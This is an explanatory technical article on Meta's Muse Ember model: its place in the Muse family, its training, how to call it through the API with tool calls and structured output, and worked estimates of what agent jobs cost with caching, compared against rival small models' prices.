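# Muse Ember, Meta's low-cost model for agent subtasks

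## What Muse Ember is and why Meta built it

Muse Ember is a large language model that takes in text and other data and generates text. Meta released it on November 9, 2026 as the low-cost member of its Muse family. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends it for "the work agents repeat all day" and lists tool calls, coding subtasks, routing, extraction and the parsing of long documents. Routing means working out which tool, model or person should handle a request, and extraction means pulling particular facts, such as dates and sums, out of a document.

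Developers can use Ember through the Meta Model API, which lets their programs send requests to Meta's servers, or through Muse Code, Meta's programming assistant. *Muse Ember* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, also lists Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud. In *Simon Willison's Weblog*, the developer Willison (2026) put Ember in the same class as Anthropic's Claude Haiku and OpenAI's GPT Luna, which are those companies' low-priced models. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models at the time, cost 80 times as much as Ember per unit of text.

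Several companies tried Ember before the release. Box, which stores business documents, had it compare contracts clause by clause with a company's negotiating rules. Saoud Rizwan, the founder of the coding-agent company Cline, recommended it to teams "cutting costs by running it as the subagent in their harness". Meta published both companies' remarks in its announcement, so they are endorsements rather than tests.

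### An agent at work on a bug

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice whenever a customer enters a discount code, and a programmer hands the bug to an agent. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing until the task is done. The model only generates text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it a list of tools, runs the commands it writes and sends back their output. Muse Code is a harness that Meta offers for "multi-agent coding in your terminal". Meta says its models also work with other companies' harnesses, including OpenCode and Claude Code.

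The first call to the model contains the bug report, standing instructions and the list of tools. The model replies with a request to search the code for the word "discount", and the harness runs the search and returns eleven file names. The model then requests one file, then another, then a run of the shop's tests, one of which fails. It requests the file behind the failing test, changes a line and runs the tests again. A different test fails, so the model makes another edit, reruns the tests and finally writes a two-sentence summary for the programmer.

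All this might take twenty calls. Perhaps two of them are hard, because the agent must work out which of several tax functions is at fault and whether fixing it will break refunds that depend on it. The other eighteen name a file, start a test or check whether the output contains the word "failed".

Models read and write in tokens, which are units of text, image or sound, and providers bill by the token. An English token is about three quarters of a word. Most replies in the example are short, perhaps 100 tokens each, but the input is long because a model retains nothing between calls and has to process the job's whole history every time. If the opening prompt has 4,000 tokens and each step adds 1,500 (file contents, test output and the model's own reply), the twentieth call has 32,500 tokens of input. The twenty calls together have 365,000 tokens of input and only about 2,000 of output.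 About 91% of that input is repeated from the previous call. Providers store the processed form of this repeated text and bill it at a lower rate as cached input.

Each call also has to fit in the model's context window, the most tokens it can take into account at once. *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) lists Ember's window as 1 million tokens. The tax bug would use about 3% of that, and a set of long contracts could use most of it.

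The count above leaves out reasoning tokens, which current models generate to work through a task before answering. Providers offer a setting, called reasoning effort, that lets customers choose how much of this reasoning to pay for. Cursor's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists six levels for an earlier Muse model, from minimal to max, with higher levels using more reasoning tokens per step. High effort might improve the answer to the question about refunds, but it doesn't help with the request to open a file.

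An agent can also pass part of its job to a subagent, a second agent that does a limited task and reports back. In the shop's case, the main agent might ask a subagent to "find every function that computes tax". The subagent reads forty files in its own context window and returns a list of five names, so the other thirty-five files never enter the main agent's history. Subagents can also run in parallel. Meta's newsroom version of *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes one agent drafting the itinerary for a family trip to Florida while another compares Orlando with the Keys and a third looks for things for children to do.

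The subagents don't have to run on the same model as the agent in charge. A stronger model, the planner, can break the task into steps, and a cheaper one, the executor, can carry them out. Deutscher says this arrangement is common, and Meta says it optimized Ember for the executor role.

The case for a cheap executor depends on how much of the work is easy. In *Small Models Have Arrived* (2026), the software entrepreneur Calvin French-Owen reports a friend's estimate that about 95% of the work of running several companies is routine follow-up, and only the rest needs unusual intelligence. This is one manager's impression of human work, not a measurement of agents' calls. French-Owen's own trial, which is more relevant, had a model research a person's interests and build a personalized daily news page. This cost about $1 with the previous generation's mid-priced models and about $0.10 with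 an earlier version of GPT Luna, with results that French-Owen called "pretty decent".

A model has to get even easy steps right nearly every time. If it has a 98% chance of getting each of twenty steps right, and any uncaught error spoils the job, it completes the whole job only about 67% of the time (0.98^20). At 99.5% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. This is probably why Meta sells a reasoning model for work that looks clerical.

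Meta runs an assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram and pays for every reasoning token it uses, so it has its own reasons to want a low-cost model. In April, Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that bringing reasoning to billions of users requires using reasoning tokens efficiently. It had trained Spark with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for long thinking, and on some tests the model learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens.

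### The Muse family

Ember is the latest in a line of models that began in April 2026 and marked a new start for Meta. Its earlier Llama models had open weights, meaning that Meta published the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone could run the models on their own machines, modify them and keep using them whatever Meta did next. After the release of Llama 4, critics alleged that its training data contained the answers to benchmark tests. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI in June 2025, made Scale AI's cofounder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and hired researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta named the reorganized group Meta Superintelligence Labs.

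| Model | Release | Weights | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026; version 1.3 on September 2 | Closed | Meta's apps, later also the Meta Model API |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | Download, runs on the user's own hardware |
| Muse Wonder | October 12, 2026 | Closed | Meta Model API, Muse Code |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 12, 2026 | Closed | Muse Code, for subscribers |
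| Muse Ember | November 9, 2026; version 1.1 on December 8 | Closed | Meta Model API, Muse Code |

Spark was the group's first model, and Meta called it "small and fast by design". It was also proprietary, which worried developers who had built on Llama. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promising that the family would include new open-source models. So far Glimmer is the only one. According to its model card, which the Hugging Face user arpecious reproduces in *Optime 30B*, Glimmer has 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), carries the permissive Apache 2.0 license, and runs on consumer hardware without a network connection. Like Ember, Glimmer is for agents. InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta trained it to diagnose a failed command and try another way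 instead of stopping.

Wonder and Wonder Full are the large models of the family. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Wonder Full with Spark 1.3 on tasks that Meta had targeted in the later stages of training and on tasks that it had not. Judging by Spark's record, Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than its score on the targeted ones would have predicted. Meta's explanation is that training carries over further to other tasks when the underlying model is larger. The comparison covers only those two models. But if the pattern also holds for smaller models, Ember's performance should drop more than that of the larger models on work outside the kinds Meta lists for it, so a buyer with unusual tasks has reason to run a trial first.

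Ember 1.0 scores close to Spark 1.3 on more familiar tasks. TrustList notes that Ember scored 36 on a composite of tests, while Meta reports 37 for Spark, which costs more than eight times as much per token.

Ember has closed weights. TrustList did not find them offered on Meta's page, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists the model as proprietary. Someone who needs to keep documents off outside servers, or to keep using one version for years, would have to consider Glimmer or another company's open model.

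### Training with Muse Wonder Full

According to TrustList, Meta says Ember is the first model it trained using Muse Wonder Full. Deutscher reports the same statement but gives the name as "Muse Wonder", and adds that Meta did not specify what part of the work the larger model did, so the meaning of "trained using" is unclear.

Researchers call it distillation when a large model acts as a teacher for a small one, the student. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every token that might come next, but ordinary training text shows only the token that did. If a line of the shop's code begins "total = subtotal -" and continues with "discount", the small model learns only that this word was right. A large model could supply a probability for every token, say 80% for "discount", 15% for "coupon" and next to nothing for most others. The student then also learns from that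 line that "coupon" was a sensible alternative. If the teacher gives token x the probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), training reduces the sum of −p(x) log q(x) over all tokens, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Meta described how it did this for Glimmer, with Spark as the teacher, in a text published by IT-Online. Glimmer first learned from Spark's token scores on a mix of data similar to Spark's own. It then trained on longer documents, more examples of agents at work and fuller reasoning. In the last phase, Meta combined worked examples, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores it token by token, so the corrections target mistakes the student makes.

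"Trained using" could instead mean that the large model did some of the engineers' work, such as writing practice tasks, grading attempts or managing the training runs. Deutscher leans toward this reading and suggests the work was in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's abilities with additional data. Deutscher cites a demonstration by the company Thinking Machines in which a fairly small model carried out post-training from start to finish. Meta's October announcement doesn't settle the matter because it refers only to using Wonder "to develop specialized models".

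The difference matters to developers who use Wonder to check Ember's work. If Ember learned from Wonder's outputs, it may have picked up some of Wonder's errors, and both models could miss the same mistakes.

Meta has also published more about Glimmer's design than about Ember's. *Muse Glimmer* gives the layout of the model's layers and the size of each part, 28 billion parameters for text and 2 billion for images. Meta has given neither a parameter count nor an architecture for Ember. Taken literally, "our smallest" would put Ember below Glimmer's 30 billion parameters. But Meta may have been comparing only the models it runs on its own servers, or counting only the parameters active for any one token, which in some designs are a small fraction of the total. Ember's price is not reliable evidence of its size either, since Meta could be selling it below cost.

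### Version 1.1

Meta replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1 on December 8, 2026, after four weeks and a day. Meta's *Muse Ember 1.1* (2026) describes the new version as better at agent work, coding and images, and as costing about half as much for an average test task. Meta also cut the price per token and dropped its surcharge on long prompts.

Part of the saving comes from the model itself. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse Ember 1.1 with major efficiency improvements* that version 1.1 needs less hardware, which Meta explains by saying that "longer contexts now add much less to our cost per new token". Deutscher takes this as a hint that Meta changed the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. This is plausible because the standard design compares every new token with all earlier ones, so a token at the end of a 500,000-token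 prompt takes far more work than one near the start. Meta has already reduced this work in Glimmer, where three out of four layers limit the comparison to a window of 2,048 tokens and only the fourth covers the full text. Meta has not said whether Ember 1.1 works this way.

Because Meta replaced version 1.0 quickly, many published statements about "Muse Ember" are ambiguous. Reviews and price lists from November describe version 1.0 (API identifier muse-ember-1.0), and their price and performance figures are out of date for anyone starting with the model now.

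## Calling the model: inputs, settings and limits

Every request to the Meta Model API must include the identifier for a specific model version. TrustList gives the identifier for Ember 1.0 as muse-ember-1.0. The identifier for version 1.1 is probably muse-ember-1.1, since Meta's other names follow the same pattern (muse-spark-1.1, muse-spark-1.2), but developers can use the API to list the exact names.

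Much of Meta's API documentation dates from the summer of 2026, before Ember came out, and uses Spark in its examples. Ember runs on the same API, so most of the instructions should apply to it too. A few settings need testing with a trial request first.

### From an account to a first call

A developer creates a key in the "API keys" tab of the Model API dashboard and copies it immediately, because the dashboard displays it only once. The key works like a password, and the developer's program sends it with each request in the Authorization header, after the word "Bearer". Meta's *Authentication* recommends keeping the key out of the code and storing it in an environment variable named MODEL_API_KEY, which Meta's own programming libraries read. LiteLLM, a library that gives programs one interface to many companies' models, reads META_API_KEY instead, so a developer who switches between the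 two can get an error even with a valid key.

All the keys on a team share the same rate limits, which cap how much the team can send in a given time. Ten subagents working in parallel therefore share one allowance, even if each has its own key. Separate keys are still useful because the developer can delete a leaked one without stopping the other programs. A leaked key also gives a stranger access to the team's uploaded files, so a phone app should send its requests through the developer's server instead of carrying a key itself.

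A good first request is a GET to /v1/models on api.meta.ai, which tests the key and returns the available models, newest first. According to Meta's *Models*, identifiers ending in "-contributor" belong to a discounted tier in which Meta may train on the customer's data, so it's worth checking the full identifier.

The developer can then send a POST request to /v1/responses with a body like this one, replacing the identifier with the current one from the list:

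```json
{
  "model": "muse-ember-1.0",
  "input": "Summarize this complaint in one sentence: ..."
}
```

This body uses the Responses format, one of three that the API accepts. OpenAI designed Responses and the older Chat Completions, and Anthropic designed the third, Messages, which Claude Code uses. Chat Completions takes the conversation as a list of messages, while Responses takes a list of items, in which each tool request or result is a separate entry alongside the messages. Meta accepts its rivals' formats, so developers can keep software they already have. Meta's *build with muse spark* tells them to point OpenCode "or any OpenAI-compatible client" at the model, which mostly means changing the address, the key and the identifier.

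TrustList confirms only the Responses format for Ember. Meta documents Chat Completions and Messages for the API as a whole, and LiteLLM's *Meta Model API* sends all three kinds of request to the same base address, so the other two probably work with Ember as well. Responses is the safer choice for a new program. Someone whose existing program uses another format can send one test request to check whether Ember accepts it.

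*package chatoyant*, a library for the OCaml programming language, lists several gaps in the compatibility that applied to Spark in August 2026. Spark didn't support stop sequences, which are strings that end the reply when the model generates them. It also rejected any request that required the model to use a tool, whether a specific tool or any of those available. Code written for OpenAI's models may depend on either feature, so both are worth testing before moving that code to Ember.

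### Inputs and limits

| | Muse Ember | Muse Spark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | muse-ember-1.0; 1.1 via the model list | muse-spark-1.1, muse-spark-1.2 |
| Context window | 1,000,000 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Longest output | 512,000 tokens | |
| Input | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, PDF |
| Output | Text | Text |

The Ember figures come from TrustList and are for version 1.0, while the Spark figures come from Meta's documentation. The two context windows may be the same size, since 1,048,576 is 2^20 and people often round it to a million. It's safest to treat 1,000,000 as the limit. In most APIs, the input and the reply have to fit in the same window. If that holds for Ember, a program that reserves the full 512,000 tokens for output has 488,000 left for input.

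Ember very likely accepts video, because Meta says it does and Spark accepts video on the same API. TrustList lists text and images as inputs, and attributes the claim of audio and video support to Meta. Other sources give shorter lists without video, but this is weak evidence against it, since Meta's page on Spark also leaves audio out of its table and then includes it in the paragraph below. A developer whose product depends on video should still test it by sending a short clip and asking about something that is visible but not mentioned in the audio.

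Meta recommends Ember for work that includes parsing long documents, and reports its score on GDP.pdf, a test of professional work with such documents. Neither fact proves that Ember accepts PDFs directly, because a program can convert a PDF into text or page images before sending it.

Even when the API accepts a file, it may not read all of it. EmpirioLabs' *Muse Spark 1.1 API*, a reseller's listing, gives the limits as the text of the first 100 pages and images of the first 50. If Ember has the same limits, it could answer a question about termination in a 180-page supply contract without receiving the termination clause on page 140.

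The shop can avoid this by extracting the text itself. At 500 words a page, the contract comes to 90,000 words, or about 120,000 tokens, an eighth of the context window. Scanned pages have to go in as images. EmpirioLabs gives a maximum of 50 images per request, so the same contract would take four requests if it were scanned.

### One tool call, step by step

Rijo (2026), in *Tool calling*, describes a tool call as a model's way of asking software to run a named function with structured arguments. Suppose a customer emails the online shop to ask when order 48213 will arrive. Ember can't know this, but the shop's database does. The developer sends the email to the model together with a description of a tool:

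```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one order by its order number.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "order_number": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["order_number"]
  }
}
```

The model sees only this description and never the code behind it. The wording therefore affects whether the model picks the right tool, especially if the shop also has one for invoices. If the model decides to look up the order, its reply contains a request in place of an answer:

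```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_7",
  "name": "get_order",
  "arguments": "{\"order_number\": \"48213\"}"
}
```

Nothing has happened in the database yet. The developer's program reads the request, decides whether to allow it and runs its own function. It then calls the model again, adding the model's request and the result to the original input:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
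  "call_id": "call_7",
  "output": "{\"status\": \"shipped\", \"expected\": \"December 14\"}"
}
```

The model can now tell the customer that the parcel should arrive on December 14, or it can request another tool, in which case the program repeats the cycle. The tax bug in the previous section took about twenty cycles.

The call_id connects each result to its request. This matters when the model makes several requests at once, which Spark 1.1 can do, according to LiteLLM. If the customer asks about three orders, the program can look up all three at the same time and return each result under its own ID, which saves two rounds.

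Gruppetta (2026) points out in *3. How can words turn into actions?* that a request can have all the right fields and still be for the wrong thing. If the customer's email also mentions invoice 51077, the model might put that number into order_number. The format would be correct, but the shop might send the customer details of someone else's order. The program can catch this particular mistake by checking that the order belongs to the person who wrote the email.

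### Structured output

The output of routing and extraction usually goes to another program rather than a person. If the shop uses a model to sort its email into queues, the model might answer "This looks like a refund request, so I'd suggest billing" for one email and "Refunds" for the next. A person would understand both answers, but a program that looks for an exact queue name fails on the first.

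With structured output, the developer sends a schema with the request. The schema is a formal description of the fields the answer must have and the values each may take. For the email, it could have a single field called "queue" and allow only "refunds", "delivery", "repairs" and "unsure". For a contract, it could have fields for the parties, the renewal date and the notice period, with the date in a fixed format.

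Providers commonly enforce a schema while the model is generating. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the schema, and the model chooses among the rest. This guarantees that the answer has the right form, but not that it is true. It can even encourage errors, because a model that must choose a queue will choose one for an email that fits none of them. That is why the example includes "unsure". Similarly, the contract schema should allow an empty renewal date, or the model may supply a date for a contract that has none.

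Meta lists structured output among Spark's features. ReqLLM, a library for the Elixir language, requests it through the Responses format, according to its guide, *Meta Model API*. Meta recommends Ember for extraction and routing, tasks that would be awkward without structured output. The developer's program should still check each answer against the schema, since a reply that hits the output limit can stop halfway through a field.

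### Reasoning effort and the output limit

The reasoning_effort parameter sets the reasoning effort for a request. Spark 1.1 and 1.2 accept five levels: minimal, low, medium, high and xhigh. When Meta released Spark 1.3 in September, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) promised a max level after further safety testing. No setting turns reasoning off. Spark rejects requests with the effort "none" and picks its own level if the developer leaves the parameter out.

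Ember supports at least the xhigh and max effort levels, because Meta published results for both at launch. It probably supports lower levels too, since Spark does, and a test request would settle it. Meta's published scores are all at xhigh or max for version 1.0, and all at max for version 1.1. Nobody has reported how Ember performs at low effort, which a user might choose to save time and money.

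The one comparison available suggests that going from xhigh to max helps a little. In Meta's chart, the change raised version 1.0's Intelligence Index, a composite score from several tests, from 34.2 to 36.1, and the average cost of a test task from 11.6 to 13.6 cents. But max is slow. TrustList reports 3.1 minutes per task for version 1.0, which would be fine for reviewing a contract overnight but far too long for routing incoming chat messages. For routing, it makes sense to start at the lowest level the API accepts, test it on a few hundred old emails whose correct queue is known, and raise the level only if it misroutes too many.

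Reasoning also uses up the output allowance. According to EmpirioLabs, Spark's reasoning is hidden, but its tokens count toward max_tokens, the parameter that caps a reply's length. Suppose a queue name takes about 15 tokens and the shop's developer sets a cap of 200 to be safe. If the model reasons for 200 tokens before answering, the reply comes back empty, and the shop still pays for the reasoning. ReqLLM notes that Meta offers no separate token limit for reasoning, so the developer can only lower the effort or raise the cap.

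Ember's own maximum of 512,000 tokens is much less likely to cause trouble. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that version 1.1 averaged 96,000 output tokens per test task at max effort, up from 84,000 for version 1.0. Even if all of those tokens came from a single call, they would be less than a fifth of the maximum. Because of the increase, though, a cap that a developer chose for version 1.0 may be too low for version 1.1.

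### Where Ember is available

Artificial Analysis lists two places to use version 1.1, the Meta Model API and Muse Code. Meta launched Muse Code in August with Spark 1.2 as its model (Campbell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*). Muse Code runs the loop described above in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, so someone who only wants help with code can use Ember there without writing API requests.

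The evidence that Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud offer Ember is weaker. TrustList's listing, which describes version 1.0, cites a statement by Meta for both, not statements by Google or Oracle. Oracle tried Ember before the release, but that doesn't show that it sells access. A company that has to buy through one of these clouds can check the provider's own model catalog to see whether it offers Ember and which version.

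LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* also lists Ember on OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway, two services that pass requests on to many companies' models. It gives version 1.0 prices, so the entries may be out of date. Both services can set their own limits on files and output, so a program that works on Meta's API needs retesting before it moves to either one.

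## Working out what a job will cost

Meta sets separate prices for new input, cached input and output. New input is text that isn't in the cache, and output includes reasoning tokens. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.0, requests above 200,000 input tokens | Version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.07 |
| Cached input | $0.004 | $0.012 | $0.002 |
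| Output | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.35 |

The prices for version 1.0 come from EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026), and those for version 1.1 from Artificial Analysis. Levytam (2026) reports in *Meta Releases Muse Ember 1.1 With Better Coding and Lower API Prices* that version 1.1 is free through December 15, 2026, so the prices in the last column apply from December 16. Anyone who tries the model during the free period will need to record the token counts to estimate what the same work will cost later, because the bill won't show it.

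To get the cost of a job, multiply the number of tokens of each kind by its price and add the results:

```
cost = (new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) / 1,000,000
```

Suppose the online shop uses version 1.1 to sort its email. Each request has 1,000 tokens of new input (the instructions and the email), and the model generates 200 tokens, mostly reasoning. The input and output each cost $0.00007 per request, so sorting 10,000 emails costs $1.40.

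Some tools have their own charges. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Meta Sparks A Price War* that Meta's API charged $2.50 per 1,000 web searches when Spark 1.1 came out in July. If Meta charges the same with Ember, one search costs as much as 35,000 tokens of new input on version 1.1. For an agent that searches often, the searches could easily cost more than the model.

### A job with 40 calls

Agent jobs are harder to estimate because each call repeats the history of the job. For example, an agent might add a returns form to the shop's website in 40 calls. The first call has 20,000 input tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and a few files. Each later call adds 1,500 input tokens, including the model's previous reply and the result of its last action. The model generates 500 tokens per call.

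The new input is the opening 20,000 tokens plus 39 additions of 1,500, or 78,500 tokens. The last call's input is the same length, because it contains all the new input once.

Each call after the first also repeats all the input of the call before it. The second call repeats 20,000 tokens, the third 21,500, the fourth 23,000, up to 77,000 for the fortieth. These add up to 1,891,500 tokens of cached input. At 500 tokens per call, the output of the 40 calls is 20,000 tokens.

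One such job costs about $0.025 on version 1.0 and $0.016 on version 1.1. The amounts are easier to compare for 1,000 jobs:

| | Tokens per job | 1,000 jobs on version 1.0 | 1,000 jobs on version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input | 78,500 | $7.85 | $5.50 |
| Cached input | 1,891,500 | $7.57 | $3.78 |
| Output | 20,000 | $10.00 | $7.00 |
| Total | 1,990,000 | $25.42 | $16.28 |
| Total without caching | 1,990,000 | $207.00 | $144.90 |

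Output is 1% of the tokens but 43% of the cost on version 1.1. Cached input is 95% of the tokens and 23% of the cost. Without caching, the same job would cost $0.207 on version 1.0, about eight times as much.

Longer jobs cost more per call. Doubling the job to 80 calls doubles the output and nearly doubles the new input, but more than triples the cached input, to 6.2 million tokens. The total cost on version 1.1 rises from $0.016 to $0.036. Two separate jobs of 40 calls would cost $0.033, so at these prices splitting a job just to keep its history short saves little.

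Reasoning effort can matter more than the number of calls. The example allows for only 500 tokens per call, which is enough for a tool request and a little reasoning. If the model generated 2,400 tokens per call instead, its output would total 96,000 tokens, the average for version 1.1 at max effort in Artificial Analysis's tests. The job would then cost $0.043, assuming the harness doesn't send the extra reasoning back as input.

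Some comparison sites combine the three prices into one. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* defines a "blended" price that assumes seven cached input tokens and two new ones for every output token. For version 1.1, this comes to $0.05 per million tokens. At that price, the 40-call job would cost $0.10, which is six times too much, because an agent with a long history has a far higher share of cached input than the blend assumes. The blended price would be more accurate for a chatbot with short conversations.

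### What breaks caching

The estimate of $0.016 assumes that every repeated token comes from the cache and that Meta doesn't charge for storing it. The first assumption matters much more. If one in ten of the repeated tokens missed the cache and were charged at the full input price, the job would cost $0.029 on version 1.1.

A cache usually works only for the beginning of a prompt. OpenAI says its caching reuses work when requests "share the same prompt prefix", meaning that they start with exactly the same text. The provider has to process everything again from the first difference onward, even if the rest is identical, because a model's processing of each token depends on the tokens before it.

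A harness can therefore lose nearly all the savings by putting the current time at the top of the prompt. When the first line changes from "14:03" to "14:04", nothing below it matches the cache, and the 40-call job costs up to $0.145 on version 1.1. Putting the time in the newest message avoids this, because the earlier text stays the same. Reordering the tool descriptions between calls causes a similar problem, since they usually come near the start of the prompt.

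Deleting old material can also raise the cost. Suppose that on the twenty-first call the harness removes a 10,000-token file that comes right after the opening prompt. Over the remaining 20 calls, this saves 200,000 tokens of cached input, worth $0.0004 on version 1.1. But 18,500 tokens of later history no longer match the cache, and processing them again adds about $0.0013, or three times the saving. There may still be other reasons to remove the file, for example if it is out of date and might mislead the model.

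A matching prompt can still miss the cache. Large providers run many copies of a model, and Cloudflare explains that prefix caching works only if the request reaches the copy that holds the stored text. Cloudflare lets customers send a session identifier that directs related requests to the same copy. Mistral's *Prompt caching* describes a cache key that makes a match more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Providers also keep the stored text for a limited time, so an agent that waits overnight for someone's approval may find the cache empty. Meta's caching probably has similar limits.

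The second assumption, that storing input in the cache is free, isn't true of every model. According to DigitalOcean's *How to Use Prompt Caching in Serverless Inference*, storing is free for some models, but Anthropic's cost more than the usual input price on the request that fills the cache. The published prices for Ember don't include a separate charge for storing, so it is probably free. Even if Meta added 25% to the price of all new input, the 40-call job would cost only about 8% more.

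The simplest way to check is to run one real job and look at the token counts returned with each reply. In the Responses format as OpenAI designed it, the input count includes cached tokens, so the developer has to subtract them to find the new input. From the second call on, most of the input should be cached. If the cached count stays at zero, comparing the first few lines of two consecutive prompts often reveals the cause.

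### Long prompts

In version 1.0, all three prices tripled if a request had more than 200,000 input tokens. EconoTimes reports that the higher prices applied "to the entire request", so they covered the first 200,000 tokens too. A prompt of exactly 200,000 new tokens cost $0.02, and one more token raised this to $0.06.

Suppose the shop's lawyer wanted to extract every deadline from a set of contracts totaling 250,000 tokens. Sending them whole cost $0.075 in input (250,000 × $0.30 per million). Sending them in two halves of 125,000 tokens, each under the limit, cost $0.025 in total, plus a negligible amount for repeating the instructions. The surcharge applied to all 250,000 tokens; if it had applied only to the 50,000 above the limit, sending the contracts whole would have cost $0.035.

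Splitting works well for a list of deadlines, because the program can join the two lists, but not when a single answer needs information from both halves. For example, if a contract in the first half makes payment due "within the standard period" and the second half defines that period, neither request contains enough to work out the date.

The surcharge could also affect agents that never opened a long document. If the input grew as in the 40-call example, it would pass 200,000 tokens on the 122nd call. If cached tokens counted toward the limit, as the wording "input tokens" suggests, that call would have cost about $0.0036 on version 1.0, compared with $0.0012 for the call before it. Every later call would have cost at least as much unless the harness shortened the history.

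Deutscher reports that Meta dropped the surcharge in version 1.1 because long contexts now cost it less to process. The lawyer's contracts now cost $0.0175 in input whether sent in one request or two, and a single request lets the model process them all together. A prompt that fills the context window now costs $0.07, down from $0.31, assuming version 1.1 has the same window as version 1.0, which EconoTimes gives as exactly 1,048,576 tokens.

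Follow-up questions cost even less if the contracts come first in the prompt and the question last, because the stored contracts can be reused for $0.0005 each time. Ten questions about the same 250,000 tokens would cost about $0.022 in input. Developers who built a harness for version 1.0 should check whether it still splits or shortens prompts at 200,000 tokens, since doing so no longer saves money and can break caching.

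### Cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests

Someone who has no token counts yet can look at what Ember costs in published tests. Artificial Analysis reports the average cost per task in its Intelligence Index. Meta puts this at $0.136 for version 1.0 and $0.077 for version 1.1, both at max effort. That is a 43% drop, somewhat less than the halving Meta advertises.

The average is a weighted one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the index, each with a fixed share of the score. The company works out what a model's tokens cost in each test and weights the results by these shares:

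```
cost per task = sum over all tests of (share of the index × average cost of a task in that test)
```

The weights matter because the tests differ greatly in size. In two of them, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, the model answers questions without tools. Together they have 4,000 of the index's 5,156 tasks but only 25% of the weight. If each of their questions cost $0.01 and every other task cost $0.20, the simple average would be about $0.05 per task, while the weighted average would be about $0.15.

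The average number of output tokens per task makes it possible to separate the cost of output from the cost of input:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output tokens per task | 84,000 | 96,000 |
| Cost of output | $0.042 | $0.034 |
| Cost of new and cached input | $0.094 | $0.043 |
| Cost per task | $0.136 | $0.077 |

This calculation is valid only if tokens and costs are averaged the same way. They were in June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced both measures and divided total cost and total output tokens by the number of tasks. The company has since changed to a weighted average for costs. If it hadn't done the same for tokens, the split in the table would be wrong.

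The token and cost averages probably use the same weights, so the split should be about right. Suppose instead that 84,000 were a simple average and that the 4,000 questions took 10,000 output tokens each. The other 1,156 tasks would then need about 340,000 tokens each. Assuming similar token use across those tasks, the output alone would cost $0.129 per task with the index's weights, leaving less than a cent for all the input. But Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) states that cached input is most of the cost in its agent tests.

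On that basis, output was 31% of the cost on version 1.0 and is 44% on version 1.1. The cost of output fell by only a fifth because version 1.1 generates more tokens, which partly offsets the lower price. The cost of input fell by 54%. Meta's largest price cut was 50%, for cached input, so the drop can't be due to lower list prices alone. Either version 1.1 needed less input per task, or some of version 1.0's requests were long enough to incur the surcharge.

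Lower token prices don't make every job cheaper. Artificial Analysis found that both versions cost $0.07 per task in AA-3D, a separate test in which models build interactive 3D scenes. Version 1.1's prices are at least 30% lower, so it must have used considerably more tokens. It produced better scenes for the same money, ranking 10th of 34 models instead of 18th. A customer already satisfied with version 1.0's work on a similar job wouldn't save money by switching.

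The index tasks are also much larger than most of the jobs that Meta recommends Ember for. Even if only half of the $0.043 for input on version 1.1 paid for cached tokens, that half would cover about 11 million tokens per task, nearly six times as many as in the 40-call job. The results are for max effort, and the average includes tasks the model failed. An estimate of $0.077 per task would be about 500 times too high for routing email, but it is a reasonable first guess for an agent that works through a long programming job at max effort, until the developer has token counts from a trial.

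## Comparing its price with other small models

When Meta released Ember, it cost $0.10 per million tokens of new input and $0.50 per million tokens of output, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The three models differed in their prices for cached input and long prompts, which can matter more for an agent. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, are in the same price range.

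These are the latest published prices, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Ember 1.1 | $0.07 | $0.002 | $0.35 | Same price |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | Five times as much above 100,000 tokens |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.20 input and $0.75 output above 272,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | None listed |
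| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | None listed |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | None listed |

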